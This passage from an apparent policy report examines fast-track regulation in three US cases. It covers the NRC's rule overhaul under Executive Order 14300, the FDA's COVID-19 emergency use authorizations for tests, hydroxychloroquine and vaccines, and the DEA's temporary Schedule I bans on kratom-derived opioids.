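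The NRC has also acted quickly when it could avoid rulemaking. In March 2012, a year after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, it ordered US plants to prepare backup equipment for a similar disaster. An order binds particular license holders and needs no public comment first. The general rule on the same subject followed in August 2019.

### What the President ordered

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300*, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The agency was to publish its proposals within nine months and finish the revision within 18. It also had to set fixed deadlines for its licensing decisions, of at most 18 months for a new reactor and one year for extending the life of an old one. It could pause a deadline only if the applicant was at fault. To enforce the deadlines, the NRC was to cap the hourly fees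 it charges applicants for reviews.

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation, and to review only new risks in reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. The NRC had to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had reviewed the Part 53 draft, to the minimum the law allows. It also had to reduce its own staff while assigning at least 20 officials to write the new rules.

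Some of this came from Congress, which had told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. But Trump required the NRC to work on the revision with the White House budget office and with its own team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting program. Like other independent agencies, the NRC also now had to send its significant rules to OIRA.

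Those reviews took an average of 70 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026). OIRA cleared the proposal on previously tested designs in 11 days but kept the one on environmental reviews for 104. The White House had told the agency to hurry, but it also added a step that could take up several of the 18 months.

### What was finished by December 2026

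The nine months ended on February 23, 2026. The NRC published the first of its larger proposals on March 3 and was still publishing others in September. In December 2025 it had planned to propose new environmental review rules in January and finish them in June, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2025), but it did not propose them until July. OIRA caused some of that delay, though the NRC did not send OIRA the draft until March 20.

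By the time the 18 months ended on November 23, 2026, the NRC had finished rules on its internal procedures, its fees and the mandatory hearings it holds before permitting construction. In late October it announced two larger rules. The first lets applicants use data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) has tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints the agency's announcement, describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The second sets schedules for hearings in which opponents contest a license. Those hearings often took years, and the NRC now aims to complete most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

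Most of the important rules were late. The table combines those announcements with the schedule in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which dates from September 1.

| Rule | Proposed in 2026 | Days for comment | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested hearings | March 3 | 30 | Announced October 30, 2026 |
| Previously tested designs | April 2 | 32 | Announced October 22, 2026 |
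| Microreactors | May 1 | 45 | Expected January 2027 |
| Plant security | June 26 | 31 | Expected January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | July 7 | 45 | Expected February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | July 15 | 47 | Expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | July 16 | 46 | Expected February 2027 |

The chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters in September that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

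The comment periods were legal but short for such material. On July 20, six were open at once, including one for the 553-page reactor licensing proposal (Power Magazine's *Executive Order 14300*). The NRC invited no comments on its first rule under the order, issued in November 2025. It relied on the APA's exception for rules of agency procedure, although the law firm Morgan Lewis thought one of the changes would affect the public to some degree (*NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025)).

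Even so, the NRC was working much faster than before. The rule on previously tested designs took less than seven months from proposal to final text, while Part 53 took 17 months. If the agency keeps to its schedule, the large reactor licensing rule will have taken about 21 months from the President's order, compared with more than seven years for Part 53 from the act of Congress. The comparison slightly overstates the order's effect because some of the rules were already in progress, such as the one on low-level radioactive waste, which has a docket number from 2011. But a president who threatened the agency's independence clearly got it to work faster than it had when its independence was not under threat.

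### Was the NRC too cautious?

In the order, the White House argued that the NRC had held back the industry. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The White House also complained that hourly fees reward slow reviews, and that officials guard against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the pollution from other kinds of power plant. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* makes a similar case for Part 53. When the NRC announced its main licensing proposal, Nieh said the existing regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs".

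The count of reactors is weaker evidence against NRC licensing than it seems, because US utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. The two exceptions, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 but did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, at a cost of more than $30 billion. Construction problems caused most of that delay. Quicker licensing would still help companies, especially small ones that have to pay their engineers while they wait.

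The White House has a weaker case on radiation. The NRC assumes that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The order says that this model lacks a "sound scientific basis". The effects of very low doses are too small to measure reliably, so the model can be disputed, but a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in 2006 and concluded that it was consistent with the model.

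Nieh calls the order "the catalyst" for the agency's recent results. Power Magazine reports that the NRC renewed 18 licenses in the year after Trump signed it, and that the review for the Robinson plant's second renewal took less than 12 months, the fastest such review ever. This is good evidence that the NRC had been slower than it needed to be. However, it approved these renewals before finishing any of the major new reactor rules under the order. Management pressure seems to have sped up the reviews, which makes it less obvious that the agency had to rewrite so many rules at once.

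### Commissioners who can be fired

On June 13, 2025, three weeks after the order, the White House fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, effective immediately, in an email that gave no reason. Hanson, a Democrat, had chaired the NRC under President Biden and had four years left in his term. He said the dismissal was illegal and without cause. A White House spokesperson replied that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". A Republican commissioner resigned that summer, which left three members. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* probably removed any legal protection they had against being fired.

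Morgan Lewis called the number of senior staff vacancies at the agency in 2025 "unprecedented". By early 2026 the Commission again had five members and had filled important senior posts. Losing experienced managers just before the largest rewrite of its rules in decades was still a considerable risk, and the order's demand for staff cuts added to it.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned when Trump signed the order that it would compromise the regulator and make a serious accident more likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. Nieh rejected this. He told Reuters that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions and will take longer than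 18 months on a license if safety requires it.

Nobody outside the agency can easily check that. A commissioner under undue pressure might simply not object, and no document would record it. The rule on previously tested designs offers Nieh some support. Trump had told the NRC not to revisit risks that another department had already addressed, but the final rule makes applicants show that they meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one. The agency received 136 comments on the proposal and clarified the applicants' responsibilities in response.

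The NRC's treatment of outside scrutiny is less reassuring. On November 12, 2026, the agency announced that it would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, a phrase taken from Trump's order. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency used a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone raises a serious objection. Agencies use this route for changes they believe to be noncontroversial, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), but cutting back an independent safety review seems controversial. Comments are open until December 17 (Gayed, *The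 NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026).

Supporters of reform have also objected to the process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more reactors and faster licensing, asked the commissioners in June 2026 to hold a public meeting on the rewrite as a whole. Nieh (2026) replied that they had planned one but chose staff meetings on each rule instead. The alliance also criticized a plan to let the NRC skip a comment period that it must now hold after issuing a rule. When an agency has skipped comments before issuing a rule, this later period is the public's main chance to point out a mistake.

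### Errors so far

On April 13, 2026, two weeks after publishing Part 53, the NRC issued a notice that fixed errors in the text and a conflict with an environmental rule it had published on the same day (NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction* (2026)). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* calls the corrections minor. The mistakes did little harm because the agency caught them before the rule took effect, but such conflicts become more likely when more than 25 rules are changing together. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance has separately urged the NRC to keep its definitions consistent across all of them.

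The NRC also had to withdraw part of a direct final rule that put expiry dates on old regulations. It dealt separately with the section on aircraft impacts, which concerns whether a reactor could survive a large airliner crashing into it, and finished that work in April 2026.

A wrong judgment about safety would be much harder to detect than these drafting and procedural problems, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that decades without one would prove little about whether the risk had risen modestly. Inspectors could find some warning signs earlier, such as equipment failures and near misses, but only after companies have built and run reactors under the new rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* says it is not yet clear whether developers will choose the new pathway, since they can still apply under the older ones.

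It is also unclear how long the rules will last. The Innovation Reform Project (2026) argues that nuclear policy has to last long enough to build plants and repay investors. A later president could order another rewrite just as quickly and dismiss any commissioner who resisted.

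## Emergency authorization of COVID-19 tests and drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rather than an independent agency, and the President can dismiss its commissioner at any time. Before approving a new drug, the FDA normally requires clinical trials, which take years, and then spends about ten months reviewing the results. In an emergency, it can allow a product onto the market within days. It did this hundreds of times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it soon had to correct some of those decisions.

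### How an emergency use authorization works

Congress created the emergency use authorization in 2004, in a law meant to prepare the country for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Before the FDA can issue one, the Secretary of HHS, Defense or Homeland Security must determine that an emergency exists or could well occur. The HHS Secretary must then declare that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a class of products. On February 4, 2020, HHS Secretary Alex Azar made the determination for COVID-19 and issued the declaration for tests. He issued declarations for respirators, other devices, and finally drugs and vaccines by March 27, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*.

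A company, laboratory or government agency can then ask the FDA to authorize a particular product. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA must also find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For ordinary approval, a drug maker needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works. The emergency standard is lower, but the statute does not define how much evidence is enough. The FDA can therefore decide how much to require, and in 2020 its requirements ranged from very little evidence to a great deal.

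The FDA attaches conditions to each authorization. A test maker, for example, has to give doctors a fact sheet, collect data on how well the test performs, report suspected false results, and ask permission before changing the test. The FDA can revise or revoke an authorization without notice and comment when the product no longer meets the criteria, or when public health otherwise requires it. The statute leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, so judges have little to review.

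An authorization covers one product, so it is not strictly a rule. But the FDA publishes guidance on what evidence it will accept and which unauthorized products it will tolerate. Developers of COVID-19 tests had to treat this guidance as the rules, and the FDA could change it overnight. By the end of May 2020, the FDA had revised one of its templates for test applications six times.

### One test for the whole country

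The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, developed the first American test. The FDA authorized it on February 4, one day after receiving the complete application, and the CDC sent it to 115 laboratories. On February 10 the CDC told the FDA that ten state and local public health laboratories were having trouble with one of the test's components. Two days later the number had risen to 26. An FDA official who visited the CDC later that month concluded that the design was sound and that the CDC had contaminated the test while manufacturing it.

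Nobody else had an authorized test. The FDA normally rarely enforced its requirements against hospital and university laboratories that made tests for their own use. Once Azar declared an emergency, the FDA expected these laboratories to get an authorization before using their tests, so the emergency made the rules stricter for them. Many did not know that they could apply. Developers who wanted to apply struggled to get virus samples to validate their tests.

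The FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's test. It learned from news reports that far fewer were, and on February 21 the CDC confirmed that the number was seven. Three days later the laboratories' association wrote to the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asking him to let some of its members use their own tests. On February 26 the FDA allowed laboratories to run the CDC's test without the faulty component. On February 29 it let qualified laboratories start using their own tests before any FDA review, as long as they validated them, notified the agency and applied for emergency authorization within 15 business days.

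That was 19 days after the first report of trouble. An agency using notice and comment would barely have started drafting by then, but 19 days is a long time in an epidemic. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, explains part of the delay. The FDA knew about the faulty component, but it was slow to realize how little testing the laboratories were doing because it talked to the developers of authorized tests and not to the laboratories using them.

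The new policy worked quickly. Seven laboratories began testing under it in the first week, and 245 had signed up by May 11. Manufacturers working under the CDC's authorization released more than 10 million tests in the third week of March.

Test quality suffered, though. Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with design or validation. The FDA later analyzed 125 applications for laboratory-made tests and found such problems in 82. It helped many of the developers fix them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021). But it did not give these tests priority for review until May, and patients were getting results from them before then. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not say how much harm this did.

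In August 2020 HHS went further and announced that the FDA would not require review of laboratory-made tests unless it first wrote a rule through notice and comment. HHS dropped that policy in November 2021. The FDA finished a notice-and-comment rule on these tests in 2024, and a federal court struck it down the next year.

### Antibody tests without review

An antibody test shows whether someone has had a disease, not whether they have it now. On March 16, 2020, the FDA let developers market antibody tests for COVID-19 without authorization if they validated the test, notified the agency and stated on each report that the FDA had not reviewed it. Only laboratories certified for complex work were supposed to use the tests. The FDA had too few reviewers and wanted them to concentrate on tests for current infections. It expected antibody tests to be useful mainly to researchers studying how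 far the virus had spread.

By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some sellers claimed FDA approval they did not have or said their tests could diagnose a current infection. The FDA warned doctors about this on April 17. It also arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a government research center, to evaluate the tests. An FDA official told the inspector general that, as far as the agency knew, the US government had never before done such an evaluation to make regulatory decisions.

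On May 4, seven weeks after the original policy, the FDA required commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days. It had authorized only 12 antibody tests by then. The FDA also published minimum accuracy levels, under which a test should detect at least 90 percent of people who had been infected and correctly clear at least 95 percent of those who had not.

Even a test that meets these levels can mislead when few people have had the disease. If 10 people in 1,000 have been infected, the test will correctly identify 9 of them but also give a positive result to about 50 of the 990 who have not. Someone who took a positive result to mean it was safe to return to work would usually have been wrong. Shah and Shuren made this point in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* when they announced the change, and advised that some people might need two tests.

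Getting bad tests off the market took longer than changing the policy. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA had removed 167 tests from its public list by November 2020 and 225 by February 1, 2021, and by the later date it had also put 88 firms on alert lists for border inspectors. Two-thirds of the applications that the National Cancer Institute helped to evaluate lacked adequate performance data.

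Shah and Shuren, both senior FDA officials, had still defended the March policy in May. They wrote that more flexibility had been appropriate at the time and that the balance of risks and benefits had since shifted. By February 2021 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's center for medical devices, had changed his mind. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, he and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its office for diagnostic tests, called the policy flawed and wrote that "we would not have permitted serology tests to be marketed without FDA review" had they known what they knew now. (Serology tests are antibody tests.)

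Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*, summarizes Shuren and Stenzel's explanation. Doctors had seldom used antibody tests to treat patients, so the FDA did not foresee how people would use them. They said the Trump administration then promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and required insurers to pay for them, even for uses that the science did not support. Shuren and Stenzel recommended that the government set up its own program to evaluate tests before the next outbreak, so that developers would not have to search for patient samples.

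Regulators rarely admit a mistake this plainly, though the lesson they draw favors a larger role for their own agency. The inspector general reached the same conclusion about skipping review, but relied on the FDA's data without verifying it.

### Hydroxychloroquine: 79 days

Hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine are old malaria drugs. On March 19, 2020, President Trump said at a press conference that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer" against COVID-19. On March 28, a federal office that develops medicines for emergencies asked the FDA to authorize both drugs, and the FDA did so the same day.

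There was little evidence that either drug worked. Both had blocked the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. A French study of 20 patients found less virus in those who took hydroxychloroquine, but the researchers had not randomly assigned patients to treatment. The FDA's reviewers described the data as "minimal", according to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020). The FDA did limit the authorization to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial, and to drugs from the national stockpile.

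On April 13 Hahn's deputy, Amy Abernethy, alerted him to a study suggesting that chloroquine might be unsafe. On April 24 the FDA publicly warned of heart rhythm problems and told people not to take chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine outside a hospital or a trial. In mid-May a randomized trial of 150 patients found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster than ordinary care. On June 5 the researchers running a much larger British trial announced that the drug did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after issuing it.

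In the memo attached to its revocation letter, the FDA (2020) explained that, besides considering new trials, its pharmacologists had reexamined the laboratory studies from March. The researchers in those studies had compared the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish with the total amount of drug expected in the lungs, much of which is bound to tissue and cannot act on the virus. When the pharmacologists counted only the free drug, they found that the authorized doses were far too small to work and that large enough doses would have been toxic. Part of the mistake was therefore visible in evidence the FDA already had in March, and a slower review might have caught it.

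After the revocation, doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine, which remained approved for malaria, lupus and arthritis, and pressure from the White House continued. The House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority, published emails showing that Steven Hatfill, an adviser working in the White House, drafted a new request for authorization and had a Michigan hospital system submit it so that it would not appear to come from the White House. The FDA rejected the request in August. Hahn told the subcommittee that Peter Navarro, the trade adviser for whom Hatfill worked, had pressured him inappropriately.

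Whether politics produced the original authorization is less clear. Rick Bright, who ran the office that requested it, later said in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pushed for the drug. The Associated Press reported no evidence that White House efforts had changed the FDA's decisions on hydroxychloroquine or any other treatment. The revocation and the August refusal are good evidence that the agency could resist a president.

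On August 23, 2020, the day before the Republican convention, the FDA authorized blood plasma from recovered patients as a COVID-19 treatment. Trump had accused the agency of stalling, and officials at the National Institutes of Health had questioned the data. At the press conference, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn badly overstated how many lives plasma would save, and he later apologized.

### The vaccines and the election

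By then many Americans doubted that the FDA would judge a vaccine on the evidence. In a STAT and Harris Poll survey in August 2020, 78 percent said they worried that vaccine approval was being driven more by politics than by science. The health research group KFF found in early September that 62 percent worried that the Trump administration would pressure the FDA to approve a vaccine before making sure it was safe and effective. The Pew Research Center reported that the share of adults who would definitely or probably get vaccinated had fallen from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September.

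The FDA responded by asking for more evidence than "may be effective" seemed to require. In June it had said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In September it drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying. Most serious vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks, and two months of follow-up would also show whether protection faded immediately. The wait would push any authorization past the election on November 3.

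Azar's office questioned the draft, and then White House officials, including chief of staff Mark Meadows, objected to the two months. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn refused to alter the draft. He told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that reporters would find out about any change, which would "further reduce vaccine confidence".

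On October 6 the FDA put the two-month standard into briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers and published them without asking the White House for approval. Meadows called Hahn later that day to say that the formal guidance could go ahead. Trump called it "another political hit job".

The stricter standard probably added little delay. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had two months of safety data. The FDA's outside advisers met in public on December 10, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11. Meadows had called Hahn that day to demand speed and, Hahn said, made a remark that seemed to be about Hahn's job. Britain had authorized the same vaccine on December 2.

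By late November the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated had risen to 60 percent, according to Pew. The FDA's firmness may have helped, but by then the election was over and two companies had announced excellent results, so the polls cannot show how much.

Hahn concluded that the country should consider making the FDA independent of HHS. Independence might stop an HHS secretary from overruling FDA scientists, but after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the commissioner from dismissal by the President.

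### Too slow or too loose?

The best evidence for critics who think the FDA was too slow comes from February 2020. South Korea authorized a commercial test on February 4, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's, and by the end of the month South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day. The economist Alex Tabarrok and others have long argued that the FDA is too cautious because the public notices when it approves a bad drug but not when people die waiting for a good one. They would also let Americans use products that other trusted countries have approved. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 in early December 2020, so even the nine days between the British and American decisions on Pfizer's vaccine look harmful, though the first doses were scarce. Pink Sheet's *Republicans Favor Regulatory 'Leeway' On Drug Use During Emergencies, Bright Hearing Shows* reports that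 Republicans at a House hearing in May 2020 argued for wider use of experimental drugs before clinical data were available.

The opposite complaint is that a low standard of evidence invites pressure. In remarks included in a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee, former FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg called the hydroxychloroquine authorization "a step away from scientific rigor" that would expose the agency to wishful thinking and political interference. Authorizing a drug on weak evidence can also make it harder to find out what works, because researchers learn much less from patients who get the drug outside a trial. In March 2020, heavy demand for hydroxychloroquine was already making it hard to supply both the trials and the people who took it for other diseases.

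Both complaints are fair, but they concern different decisions, and the FDA's review of an application was not the main cause of delay in either case. The FDA reviewed the CDC's test in one day. The delay came from getting samples, validating tests and finding out how few laboratories could use the only authorized test. When the FDA let commercial manufacturers sell tests for current infections before review, on the same day as the antibody policy, few did. One developer that did told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for its test until the FDA had authorized it. Authorization also brought protection from lawsuits.

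Letting hospital laboratories start testing without review was a reasonable risk in February, when sick people had no other test. Skipping review was much harder to justify for antibody tests, because no patient's treatment depended on having one that month.

The FDA's repeated changes to its requirements also caused problems for test developers. In the inspector general's survey of 237 developers, 65 percent found it at least somewhat challenging to adapt to the changes. Some had validated their tests with artificial samples, as the template recommended, and then had to repeat the work with patient samples because the template had changed before anyone read their application. Most respondents had never been through any FDA approval, and one reviewer estimated that 80 percent of applications needed revision.

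The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA write templates for unknown diseases in advance and set up a direct line to laboratories. The FDA agreed to all six of the office's recommendations. In 2022, GAO advised the FDA to decide beforehand when it would tolerate unauthorized tests in an emergency. The FDA published a draft policy on such tests in May 2024, more than four years after the CDC's test failed.

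### When the emergency is over

The emergency authorizations continued after the federal public health emergency for COVID-19 ended on May 11, 2023, because they depend on separate declarations that Azar made in 2020. In March 2023, his successor, Xavier Becerra, had amended the underlying determination so that it also covered a "significant potential" for an emergency. FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19* (2026) shows that the agency was still announcing authorizations of COVID-19 devices in January 2026.

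On June 29, 2026, HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 products. Authorizations for tests and other devices will end on December 26, 2026. Those for drugs will end on June 29, 2027, more than four years after the emergency ended. HHS's stated reason was that approved treatments are now widely available, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). The long notice gives manufacturers time to seek ordinary approval for uses that still depend on an emergency authorization. The antiviral Paxlovid, for example, is approved for certain adults but available to adolescents only under an emergency authorization, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*.

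Doctors and patients rely on authorized products, so there is good reason not to end authorizations on the day an emergency ends, but the law sets no later deadline either. Declarations originally expired after one year unless the Secretary renewed them, and Congress removed that limit in 2013. Emergency bans on new synthetic drugs, by contrast, still lapse after a fixed term. Declarations from 2013 on a strain of bird flu and on MERS, another coronavirus, are still in force, although neither disease has spread widely in the United States. HHS has also continued to issue new declarations, including one in August 2025 for animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly.

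The power lasts until an official ends it, which can happen at any time, and that creates risks for people who depend on it. In August 2025 the FDA revoked the emergency authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. All three companies had ordinary approvals by then, but for narrower groups of people. Pfizer's approval did not cover children under five, so they could no longer get its vaccine.

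## Temporary bans on new synthetic drugs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts dangerous drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I carries the strictest controls and is meant for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Most entries name a single chemical, so a chemist can often escape a ban by altering the molecule slightly. In the early 1980s underground laboratories did this repeatedly, so by the time the government had banned one "designer drug", dealers were selling another.

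Congress responded in 1984 by letting the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to Schedule I without most of the ordinary procedure. This was a standing delegation, meaning lasting authority to change specified rules without a new law. The Attorney General passed the power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency within the Justice Department whose head the President can dismiss at will.

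### Thirty days' notice

To ban a drug permanently, the DEA must ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, and it cannot ban the drug if HHS recommends against control. The DEA must also weigh eight factors and let the public comment. Congress heard in 1984 that this process typically took 6 to 12 months from the time police identified a new drug.

To impose a temporary ban, the DEA must find that it is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It notifies HHS, which can object but has no veto. It publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register at least 30 days before the ban but doesn't have to invite comments. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine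 (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) explains that a ban lasts up to two years, and that the DEA can add one more year if it has begun the permanent procedure. Nobody can ask a court to review the order directly, though a person charged with a crime under it can challenge it as a defense.

The DEA must wait at least 30 days after giving notice before it bans a drug, and it often takes longer. In December 2025 it gave notice that it would ban bromazolam, a sedative related to Valium. It said the ban could start on January 14, 2026, but didn't issue the order until March 16. The notice also comes late in the process. Before banning three opioids in August 2026, the DEA wrote to HHS in December 2025, received a reply with no objection in January, finished its own analysis in May and published its notice in July, according to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). The process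 took more than eight months and was visible to the public for the last 51 days.

The time limit forces the DEA to revisit each ban, and the agency usually extends it. In December 2025, for instance, it extended its two-year ban on a synthetic cannabis substitute. It rarely lets a ban lapse, but it did in 2004 with a party drug called TFMPP.

The drug policy magazine Filter objects that the legal test is too easy to pass because all new drugs meet it (*Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria*). The objection has some merit, because a molecule invented last year cannot have an accepted medical use. The DEA also has no milder option, because the temporary power only lets it put a drug in Schedule I, where even researchers need special permission to handle it.

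### Britain's temporary orders

Britain adopted a similar power in 2011. The Home Secretary can ban a drug for up to a year with a temporary class drug order, normally after advice from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts. The order can take effect at once, but it lapses after 40 sitting days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Dealers face up to 14 years in prison. Having a small amount for personal use is not a crime, though police can confiscate it.

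The Home Secretary first used the power in April 2012, against a ketamine substitute called methoxetamine, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013. The British power has a shorter time limit than the American one and requires a vote by elected legislators within months. A mistaken British ban also does less harm, because it does not immediately make users criminals.

Britain found that even temporary bans were too slow for the number of new drugs. In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost any psychoactive substance that it had not specifically exempted, and ministers have had little need for temporary orders since. A Home Office review in 2018 found that the law had largely ended open sales in shops, but that street dealers had taken over some of the trade.

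### Kratom, 2016

Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and as a sedative in larger ones. Many Americans take the powdered leaf for pain or to get off stronger opioids. On August 31, 2016, the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the leaf's two main active compounds, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which would have outlawed kratom itself. The agency cited 660 calls to poison centers over six years and 15 deaths.

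The DEA had not asked for comments, but it received many. Kratom users marched near the White House, more than 140,000 people signed a petition, and 51 members of the House of Representatives asked for a delay. On October 13, six weeks after its announcement, the agency dropped its plan for a temporary ban and invited comments in *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016). HHS recommended a permanent ban in 2017 and withdrew the recommendation in 2018.

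The withdrawal was probably right. The CDC later examined 27,338 overdose deaths from July 2016 to December 2017 and found kratom in 152 of them. It was the only drug detected in just seven. The notice period therefore gave the public time to stop a doubtful ban before it took effect.

The campaign against the kratom ban worked because kratom already had many users and a trade group, the American Kratom Association, to organize them. A drug that reached the market a few months ago has neither, and the few scientists who might want to study it are scattered and unlikely to organize a protest.

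### Concentrated kratom, 2026

Kratom leaves contain only traces of 7-OH, but companies learned to make it from mitragynine and began selling it in tablets, gummies and drinks. These products are much more like ordinary opioids than the leaf is. The FDA sent warning letters to seven sellers in June 2025, and HHS recommended a ban on concentrated 7-OH the next month.

The law firm Venable argued in *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025) that this did not amount to an imminent hazard, noting that the case rested mainly on animal and laboratory studies, while earlier temporary bans had followed clusters of deaths. Waiting gave the government stronger evidence from actual users, but more people were poisoned in the meantime. At least six people in Los Angeles died of overdoses linked to synthetic kratom in the autumn of 2025 (Cara, *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom*, 2026).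 Poison centers received 901 reports about 7-OH in the first half of 2026, compared with 593 in all of 2025 (Diaz, *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*, 2026).

In July 2026 the DEA gave notice of a ban on products with more than a set amount of 7-OH, leaving ordinary kratom legal. A second notice covered three related opioids in any amount. One of these, MGM-16, was not yet on sale to consumers as far as the DEA knew. The agency included it because a vendor had listed it for future sale and because leaving it out would have given manufacturers an obvious replacement.

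The ban on the three opioids took effect on August 26, the day the DEA published it. Within days, a Kansas City company destroyed $10 million worth of products (Rivas, 2026, *Kansas City kratom company destroys $10 million in products after DEA crackdown*). But the DEA had made a mistake with one of the three, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl. Ordinary kratom may contain traces of it, so the order could have made sellers of plain leaf traffickers in a Schedule I drug. The American Kratom Association asked a federal judge to rule that the order did not cover natural traces (Law360, *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares*).

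HHS had meanwhile been taking public comments on the limit for 7-OH, although the temporary procedure does not require this, and it extended the comment period (HHS, *Temporary Placement of 7-Hydroxymitragynine Above a Specified Threshold in Schedule I*, 2026). On October 9 the DEA announced revised limits. The ban now covers solid products that contain more than 1 milligram per gram of 7-OH, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl or the two together, which is twice the July limit for kratom leaf. It also covers any product with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as these two compounds together, which catches products that were enriched and then diluted.

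The DEA filed the final order on December 4, and it is due to take effect on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date ...* (2026). The DEA will then have corrected its August mistake in 15 weeks, far sooner than a notice-and-comment rule would normally allow. But writing a limit that separates a drug from a plant is harder than naming a molecule, and the ban on 7-OH itself will have taken more than 16 months from the HHS recommendation, longer than Congress in 1984 thought the ordinary procedure took.

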